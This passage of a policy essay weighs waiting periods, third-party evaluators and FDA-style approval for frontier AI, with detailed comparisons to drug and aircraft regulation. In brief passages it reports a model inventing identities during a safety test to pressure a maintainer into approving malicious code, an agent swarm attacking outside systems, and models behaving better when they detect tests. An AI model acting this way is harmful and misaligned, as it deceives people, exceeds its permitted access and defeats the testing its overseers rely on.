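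Lifland's estimates for the longer wait are also generous because they assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, not just major new models. If companies could use small improvements immediately, researchers would never be far behind and the delay would shrink.

The underlying forecast is also very sensitive to its assumptions. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures model by assuming that AI learns more slowly to judge which research has real value, a skill that is hard to measure and therefore hard to train. This moves the date for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. The 20-month difference is about five times the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock estimate for the 60-day wait. An error in the date affects the forecast both with and without a wait, so it does not carry over fully to the estimated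 delay, but the 126-day estimate is still much less certain than it looks.

None of these figures measures safety. According to Amodei, the six-week training delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The total is little evidence of how serious the issues were. Even a delay that barely changes when dangerous AI arrives could be worthwhile if people use the time well.

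### Objections and replies

Many critics think the waits are far too short. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day promise to a driver slowing from 90 km/h to 85 near a cliff in fog. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days.

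Amodei can reply that the wait is meant only to stop a new model from working on its successor before anyone has had time to study the new model. An agency could also lengthen the wait later. Lifland, who wants a much longer wait and an international agreement, still considers the 14-day trial useful practice.

Other methods might slow AI more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of its computing power that a company may spend on making models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. In their comparison of caps and lags, elifland and romeo rate caps as equal or slightly better, but prefer using both, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more lasting benefits.

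Enforcing a waiting period may be harder than choosing its length. An inspector can see whether a drug is on sale, but an AI company could use a forbidden model on computers that nobody monitors. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) argues that even a delay in internal use would therefore require companies to report how they use their computing power and auditors to check those reports. The auditors would also have to judge what counts as improving capabilities. AI models already write much of the ordinary software that researchers rely on, and it is unclear which of that work a waiting period should forbid.

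The objection with the most political weight is that China would catch up. Parrack (*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) replies that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, not a research lead of a few months. A country with more computing power can run more experiments and put more AI to work, so it could slow down somewhat and stay ahead. This depends on export controls still keeping advanced chips from China. Lifland and colleagues add that Chinese companies learn from American models and might steal them, so slower progress in the United States would slow China too.

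These replies support a wait of a few months better than one of several years. A 60-day wait would use little of the American lead, even if computing power mattered less than Parrack thinks. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the United States could stay ahead by itself, and that China would therefore probably have to agree to slow down too.

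## Who tests frontier AI, and who pays the testers

A review or waiting period does little for safety unless someone competent examines the model before the period ends. Developers have mostly examined their own models, and governments have begun to test some too. By December 2026 there were also plans for private evaluators who would have either a government licence or the same access as an employee of the company they examine.

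### Testing by developers and governments

State laws rely largely on the developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law. Under it, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can verify their claims. New York and Illinois have similar laws. The arrangement is practical because the companies hold much of the expertise. But a state can verify claims only if it has people who understand them, and Ziosi thinks California needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators.

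Companies can also overestimate the strength of their own evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests and other evidence supported it.

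Developers don't pay government testers, but the testers may see only what developers choose to show them. The NSA's tests under the June 2026 order cover only hacking, and developers can decline to take part. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models.

### Amodei's FAA model and Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed that Congress model AI regulation on the FAA. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a certain computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The tester could be a government agency like the FAA or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

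The FAA is a strange example of government testing, since it delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing. Amodei's private testing option is closer to how the FAA works in practice, except that the testers would not be the manufacturer's employees.

Anthropic then turned the proposal into a draft bill and showed it privately to members of Congress. Politico obtained a copy, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's report. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each company and its frontier models. The company could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Because the 72 hours start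 only when the assessment is complete, this rule alone would not require an evaluator who saw a danger in the first week of a two-month assessment to report it that week.

The department could not block the model on its own. It would have to convince a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* mocks the cut-off for ignoring a model that would cause $999 million of damage and kill 49 people, though any numerical threshold has this problem. The word "imminent" may matter more, because a test before release usually shows what a model can do, and proving that someone is about to use it that way is much harder.

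The bill is also narrower than Amodei's June proposal. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, so automated research alone would no longer be a reason to block a model.

Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved. Over the summer, after a hurried series of phone calls with company executives, the government imposed export controls that shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models. A court would protect developers from such decisions. But the government would bear the burden of proof, as it did under the 1938 drug law, and the model could stay in use unless the judge ordered otherwise.

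Congress was considering other bills in October. One of them, the FRONTIER Act in the House, would also let the government stop risky models. Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups wanted a larger government role than the Senate's negotiators had planned.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control they agreed to:

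1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved.

The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

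The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices, according to Mascellino. Until they set those standards, outside auditors may have no common basis for their audits. An FAA designee, by contrast, checked a design against regulations the FAA had already written.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing comes too late, because a company may have been using the model internally for months, and is too narrow, because the risk depends partly on the company's own monitoring and procedures. One of its examples is an incident earlier in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, well before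 there was a final version to test. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound for any danger that appears during development.

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to having embedded evaluators, who would verify that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Unlike bank supervisors, who have legal powers, Anthropic's evaluators have only the access that the company gives them.

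The first team came from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require METR to remove sensitive information, which may include the evidence that readers need to judge those conclusions.

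Anthropic also chose SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand this kind of evaluation. Spread evenly, their combined investment would be at least $400 million a year, more than a quarter of what the FDA collected in drug fees in fiscal 2025.

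According to the same announcement, there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but the unit doing the evaluations might find that harder. Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason to want the AI industry to grow.

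### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's 2026 study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research shows what outsiders can learn and what they can tell the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

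Nine of those eleven weeks came before Anthropic announced employee-like access. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. The assessment is therefore an imperfect test of the embedded arrangement.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index that combines many test scores:

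| Measure | Speed relative to the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Central estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The 1.4 could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent speed-up look too large, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, that guess implies that Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

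Readers cannot check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. The redactions covered key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on it, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing. Anthropic's reason may be genuine, since publishing ways to speed up AI progress would undermine an effort to slow it down.

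The access revealed something outsiders could not have seen. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

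This criticism suggests that METR was willing to disagree with its host, but it was a mild test of METR's independence, because Amodei had been saying since September that AI was accelerating AI research and that companies should slow down. A finding that Anthropic devoted less computing power to safety than it implied would have been more awkward. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but the company dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. A cap on computing power for capabilities research would depend on this kind of check.

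### Comparison with aircraft delegation

The FAA's old designees and Boeing's ODA unit differed mainly in who controlled their appointments. The table compares both with the arrangements for AI. Anthropic's draft bill is confidential, and some of its terms are unclear from press accounts.

| | Who appoints the testers | Who pays | Who can remove them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAA's individual designees | The FAA | Their employer or clients | The FAA |
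| Boeing's ODA unit | Boeing, with FAA approval of new members since 2022 | Boeing | Boeing, though the FAA can withdraw the unit's authorisation |
| AI developer's own staff | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Government testers | The government | Taxpayers | The government, though a developer can refuse the tests |
| Evaluators under the draft bill | They register with the Commerce Department, but it is unclear who assigns them | The developer may pay | Unclear |
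| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invited METR | No payment for the November assessment, but free use of Anthropic's models | Anthropic can end the access |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer |

Disclosure matters as much as appointment, because Boeing's staff knew things about MCAS that never reached the FAA.

| | What the testers disclose | Who hears a dissent | Whether the government can check the work |
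| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAA's individual designees | Their findings, to the FAA | An adviser at the FAA | Yes, by watching them at work |
| Boeing's ODA unit | Its findings, to the FAA, but not every safety concern at the time of the MAX | Managers in the unit, and FAA advisers since the 2020 law | Yes, by audit or by keeping the work itself |
| AI developer's own staff | State laws make the developer publish some safety information and report serious incidents | The developer's managers | Partly, under state law |
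| Government testers | Their results, to the government | Their own agency | It does the work itself |
| Evaluators under the draft bill | Imminent dangers, within 72 hours of finishing | The Commerce Department, if the danger is imminent | Unclear, though the department can take a danger to court |
| METR at Anthropic | Its conclusions, to the public, after redactions | The public | The arrangement gives it no right to |
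| Auditors under the White House Accord | Their reports, to a board committee | The board committee | The accord gives it no legal power to |

The private organisations in Amodei's June proposal would most resemble the old designees, especially those who worked as consultants for several clients. The government would authorise and inspect these organisations, so they could lose their business if they did poor work. Evaluators under the draft bill resemble designees less, because registering with a department may be much easier than being appointed by it. But their duty to report imminent dangers would be stronger than the one Boeing's engineers had on the MAX.

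The internal safety teams in the White House Accord look more like ODA units. Like the Boeing employees who reported undue pressure, their members check colleagues' work and depend on the same company for pay and promotion. They also lack the FAA approval and audits that ODA units have. The board committee may help by letting them bypass the managers responsible for the product.

METR's role at Anthropic differs from both. METR's staff work for a separate organisation and can publish what they think, which Boeing engineers acting for the FAA could not do. But Anthropic needs nothing from METR before it releases a model, whereas Boeing could not sell the MAX until someone had made the compliance findings. An AI company therefore has less reason to press evaluators for approval and more reason to control what they see and publish. The redactions and the abandoned check fit this pattern, whatever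 Anthropic's motives were.

The accord's outside auditors are closer to a company's financial auditors than to anyone in aircraft certification. Government testers resemble the FAA's own engineers, but they lack the power to refuse approval.

### Capture by the companies

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic and too small, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

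In the November assessment, METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, so an evaluator can depend on a company for permission to do its work even when the company doesn't pay it.

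The draft bill's payment rule would stop a developer from paying an evaluator more for a favourable result, but apparently not from hiring a different one next time. Drug companies also pay for their own reviews, but they cannot take an application to a more agreeable regulator. If AI developers paid into a common fund and the Commerce Department assigned the evaluators, developers could still finance the work without choosing who did it.

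Critics also use "regulatory capture" to mean that a large company is writing rules that suit itself. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has faced this accusation for years. The draft bill offers some support for it, since the bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation and forbid any other federal department to suspend a model. But its thresholds mirror California's, and Anthropic would have to submit to evaluations that no federal law now requires. The terms deserve scrutiny because of who wrote them, but their authorship doesn't make them wrong.

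### Could the government do it alone?

The usual argument for private evaluators is that the government doesn't have enough people. METR's assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's time, or roughly 1,100 hours, a seventh of what the FDA spends on a new drug application. Suppose five developers each needed an assessment of that size in each of Amodei's four risk areas, four times a year. Those 80 assessments a year would occupy just under 50 people, about as many as worked in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing.

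That is probably too low, because METR worked mainly from the company's data and interviews, and running new tests on a dangerous model takes longer. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the government could afford it. Finding suitable people would be harder. They need to understand how a test can mislead, for example because a model behaves well when it detects the test. They also have to keep the model contained. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real harm.

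People with these skills can easily find work at the companies. Two contributors to the California study that Ziosi helped write have since joined AI companies, one Anthropic and the other OpenAI. Private evaluators may be able to recruit more flexibly than a government department, but they compete for the same people, and licensing evaluators doesn't increase the number of people qualified to do the work.

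The Commerce Department would need some experts of its own even under Anthropic's bill. To persuade a judge that a danger was imminent, it would have to defend the evaluators' evidence against the developer, which knows the model better than anyone and may have paid for the evaluation.

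## Where permit review and AI oversight differ

A permit system designed for drugs or aircraft might work badly for AI even if the government has enough expert staff. Carpenter and Ezell examined this problem for FDA-style approval. Daniel Carpenter also led the main research on the FDA's review deadlines, so he knows the drug system's faults as well as its strengths.

They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The two requirements reinforce each other. Because the regulator can refuse, companies test more and follow the regulator's methods more closely. A rule that only requires companies to report their tests, as President Biden's 2023 order did, gives them less reason to do either.

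Approval works for drugs partly because the FDA can tell one molecule from another, knows which companies are developing them and can see that trials are taking place. Researchers also know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and how to measure it. Carpenter and Ezell think these conditions may not yet hold for frontier AI, although they could in future.

### An unclear product, unknown harms and risks that spread

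An AI model can change after its developer releases it. A customer can fine-tune it (train it further on new data) or connect it to software that gives it tools and memory. Either change can make the model more dangerous, so the law would have to specify which changes create a new product. Such changes also make evidence harder to combine. The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but an accident with one altered model is weaker evidence about the others. Testers can try likely alterations, but not every combination.

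The second difficulty is that nobody can list all the ways a very capable model might cause harm, let alone give each a probability. Testers often use red teaming, in which they attack a model to make it misbehave, but they mainly look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the years before the 2008 crisis, when stress tests of financial institutions did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn against the opposite mistake of restricting a model just because someone can imagine it ending the world.

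Finally, AI risks can spread more widely than drug risks. An unapproved drug mainly harms the people who take it, and a failed drug usually stays with the company. But thieves could steal an AI model that its developer had decided not to release and use it against people in any country. A national AI permit therefore protects that country's public less than a drug permit does.

### Starting with lighter rules

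Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but they suggest that governments learn from lighter rules first and consider combining approval with other kinds of regulation. They do not set out a complete scheme. The FDA developed in a similar way. A 1906 law let the government act against bad drugs only once they were on sale, and laws passed in 1938 and 1962 added review before sale. Advances in pharmacology and statistics helped make these later requirements workable.

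Registration and reporting rules for AI could show which definitions and tests are useful enough to support approval later. California's frontier AI law is one experiment with such rules, and Ziosi expects the state's choices in implementing it to affect policy elsewhere.

However, Congress took 56 years to get from the 1906 drug law to the 1962 amendments, and it acted after disasters. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning from experience could fail if the first severe AI accident is very hard to recover from. Near misses can teach some of the same lessons with less harm. Amodei says every frontier company should act as if the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had happened to it.

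### Danger before release

A permit to sell comes too late if a model can escape its developer's control, or help build a more dangerous successor, while the company is still using it internally. But existing permit systems have earlier checks. Drug companies need the FDA's permission before they test a drug on people, and utilities needed a construction permit long before they could start a reactor. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, recommends in *Safe before sale* (2023) that developers notify regulators before large training runs.

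Approval before training would have the same weakness as the old construction permits, which the AEC issued when engineers had designed only about a third of the reactor. Reviewers could examine the company's security and monitoring plans but not the model's behaviour, because the model would not exist yet.

A check before internal use would be better timed but harder to enforce. The owner of a data centre can notice a huge training run, but may not be able to distinguish researchers' use of a finished model from any other use. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who is cautious about new regulation, finds this kind of check more practical than a ban on self-improving AI. He still asks who would decide that a model is safe enough to help build its successor.

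### Updates and recalls

Developers may update a model every few weeks, which seems too often for every update to go through a review lasting months. Drug companies also change their products often, and in fiscal 2025 they sent the FDA about 24 proposed changes to existing products for every original application. An AI regulator could, like the FDA, give small changes a lighter review. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers to document planned and foreseeable changes in advance.

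The FDA clears some medical devices because they resemble one already on the market, and after several generations the newest may have little in common with the original. Researchers call this danger "predicate creep". The Boeing 737 had a similar history. Comparing each update to an AI model with the last fully reviewed version, as in the checkpoint proposal for waiting periods, would limit the drift.

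Some AI models are easier to recall than drugs, and others are harder. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it from every customer almost at once. If the developer has published the weights, anyone may have a copy. The Ada Lovelace Institute would require hosting sites to remove harmful models, but that would not remove copies people have already downloaded. This is a good reason to require a stricter review before a company publishes weights than before it sells access.

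A promise to study a product after approval is a poor substitute for early review. Carpenter and Ezell cite a finding that five years after the FDA's 2008 drug approvals, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to study those drugs further.

### What would count as passing?

In a drug trial, researchers measure an agreed endpoint, such as survival. The AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, points out in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that makers of general-purpose AI are much less likely to make specific, testable claims.

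The problem is not a shortage of data. Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure. The highest risk per patient, p, that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05

which gives a p of about 1 in 1,000. Testers could give an AI model 3,000 tasks and reach the same limit for a dangerous action. They could also run three million short tasks, far more than any drug trial has patients, and lower the limit to one in a million. But the calculation assumes that the tests resemble later use. A model may behave better when it detects a test, and the task that causes a disaster may be one that nobody thought to include. Running more of the same tests solves neither problem.

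Some dangers are easier to test for than others. A model either breaks into a practice computer network or fails, so a regulator could set a standard for hacking ability sooner than one for honesty. The policy proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have federal agencies publish hazard levels within six months, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and disease laboratories. Agencies could probably write the levels that quickly, but they would still need the missing tests to decide which level a new model belongs to.

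### A few large applicants and scarce experts

The FDA receives applications from many drug companies, while only a handful of companies develop frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell think approval is easier with few companies because the regulator can watch each one closely. In this respect AI resembles airliners more than drugs, but the 737 MAX shows how much pressure can build up around a single approval. If five developers funded a regulator equally, each would supply a fifth of its budget, which could make the regulator reluctant to upset any of them.

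AI companies can pay experts far more than governments usually do, but a government could afford high salaries for a small staff. Fifty evaluators at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, about 3% of the FDA's annual income from drug fees. The main obstacle would be government pay rules.

A private regulator would have more freedom over pay. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might agree on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body would have to keep the companies it supervised from controlling it.

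### Rivals abroad

A sales permit requirement also binds foreign companies that want American customers, as drug approval does. It does not stop them from developing a dangerous model or publishing its weights from another country. Strict rules might encourage developers to move abroad.

Carpenter and Ezell note that lax drug rules abroad did not force the United States to relax its own. Europe moved towards the stricter American standards, and many observers now consider Europe stricter than the United States. This is only mildly reassuring for AI, because a government gains little from letting its citizens take unsafe drugs but may expect a military advantage from developing AI faster than its rivals.

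Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, puts the American lead over China at several months, so a delay longer than that would probably need Chinese cooperation. The United States has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would require much less cooperation than a shared permit system.

### Screening and pacing

Permit review is meant to screen out unsafe products, and the delay it causes is an unwanted side effect. If the FDA could examine a drug perfectly in one day, it would do its job better. Perfect one-day reviews of AI models would delay safe models by only a day and so would do almost nothing to pace the technology.

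Pacing deliberately delays AI development to give safety researchers, legislators and people who defend computer systems time to catch up. Lifland and colleagues define it as controlling when developers in one or more countries reach a specified level of capability. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to have the faults that now need study.

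Leicht (2026) observes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that a person might want safety standards for AI without a slowdown, or a slowdown with few safety standards. He describes three ways to pace AI: limiting resources such as computing power, requiring models to pass safety standards before development continues, and limiting how much progress companies may make in a given time. Only the safety standards require a reviewer to judge whether a particular model is safe.

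Westover argues that screening would be a poor way to pace AI even if it were perfectly accurate. A company could still advance at full speed until a model failed screening, and thieves could steal its methods in the meantime. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. In practice, nobody knows how to show convincingly that a very capable model is safe, so he thinks auditors under pressure would probably approve dangerous ones. He would rather bar companies from using a model for AI research for six months, or limit the computing power they use for it. These rules don't require anyone to judge whether a model is safe, but they also delay harmless models.

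His second argument is weaker for dangers that testers can measure, such as hacking. Screening and pacing can also work together. Lifland, who gave feedback on Westover's essay, also prefers limits on computing power. But Lifland thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models too, even though its decisions would be contentious.

Pacing AI by oversight capacity uses one queue both to screen models and to delay them, and these aims conflict. Hiring more reviewers improves screening but shortens the delay. A government that wanted more delay would have to understaff the office, which would make its reviews worse. The queue would also hold up whichever models arrived at a busy time, regardless of how dangerous they were. A fixed waiting period avoids the conflict over staffing because its length does not depend on the number of reviewers.

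### The case against approval before release

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* opposes AI approval requirements on principle. The essay responds to Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, who had said the government was considering allowing the release of advanced models only after developers proved them safe, as with drugs. It continues a criticism of AI licensing that Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson published in 2023.

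The essay mainly argues, as economists did about the drug lag, that people die waiting for useful products and nobody blames the regulator. The loss could be greater for AI, because a single model can help with medicine, cybersecurity and much else. The essay also contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model often stays in use.

That contrast exaggerates the likely delay, since most of those years go to research and trials, not FDA review. People would also keep the previous model while they waited. If each new model arrived two months late, they would go without its improvements over the old one for those two months. That loss could still be large if the new model could do something important that no earlier one could.

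The essay's point about competition is harder to answer. Large companies can afford lawyers and delays that would ruin a start-up, and both AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledge that FDA rules favor large companies in this way. The essay also argues that requiring a permit for software that produces speech may violate the First Amendment. If the courts agreed, they could strike down an approval requirement regardless of its other merits.

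KatjaGrace (2026) takes the opposite view in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considering the harm from too much AI regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little. A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. If a delay costs $1 trillion in lost benefits and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than annual world output, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. A far smaller reduction would be enough if the catastrophe could kill everyone. But a review that cannot recognise a dangerous model may not reduce the probability at all, so even people who take the risk seriously can reasonably doubt that requiring approval is worth the cost.

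### Which parts of the FDA to borrow

Approval still has support. Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for an FDA-style system in October 2026. Groups that have studied the FDA closely tend to recommend parts of its system.

AI Now takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It thinks FDA methods suit particular applications, such as a program that screens job applicants, because a regulator can ask whether the program works and whom it harms. For the general models on which applications are built, it suggests looking to how financial regulators handle risks to the whole system. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which interviewed 20 experts, would require approval for the general models too, because their faults can spread to every product that uses them.

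The best place for a check depends on the danger. Unfair hiring decisions show up in the hiring software built on a model, but someone seeking help with a biological weapon can go straight to the general model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's position therefore suits frontier risks better, though AI Now's objection that nobody can list the possible harms in advance still applies. The institute partly allows for this by proposing to start with light approval requirements and strong transparency, and to set firm thresholds only once regulators agree on tests.

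AI Now also values the FDA as a source of knowledge. Drug companies learned much of what they know about their products because they had to produce evidence for the regulator. AI companies could be required to produce evidence of benefits as well as harms, which would help settle the argument about what is lost through delay. But the FDA has help that an AI regulator would lack, since doctors can decline to prescribe an approved drug and insurers can decline to pay for it.

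### Which lessons carry over

Lessons about how officials and companies behave mostly apply to AI, because the same incentives would be at work, but lessons that depend on the nature of the product are much less reliable.

| Lesson from drugs, reactors and aircraft | Does it apply to frontier AI? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The default rule determines whether a shortage of reviewers slows the industry or weakens the review | Yes | This follows from the law, whatever the product |
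| Reviewers come under pressure when the applicant controls their pay or access | Yes | AI companies have the same commercial reasons to hurry as Boeing had |
| Reviewers overlook dangers that the company has not explained | Yes, probably more so | AI developers hold most of the data and expertise |
| Officials tend to decide just before a deadline | Yes | They would face similar criticism for being late |
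| Company fees can pay for reviewers when taxes do not | Partly | The companies can afford it, but the regulator would depend on very few of them |
| Approving a standard design saves work later | Partly | Related models share some evidence, but each generation lasts months, not decades |
| Regulators can withdraw a product after a mistake | Only if the developer keeps control of the weights | Nobody can recall every copy of published weights |
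| A check before sale comes early enough | No | A model can cause harm, or help build its successor, during internal use |
| Records of past approvals can show whether faster review is riskier | No | There are too few frontier models, and the worst accidents may never have happened before |
| Estimates of lives lost to slow drug approval show the cost of delay | No | They depend on the benefits of particular medicines |
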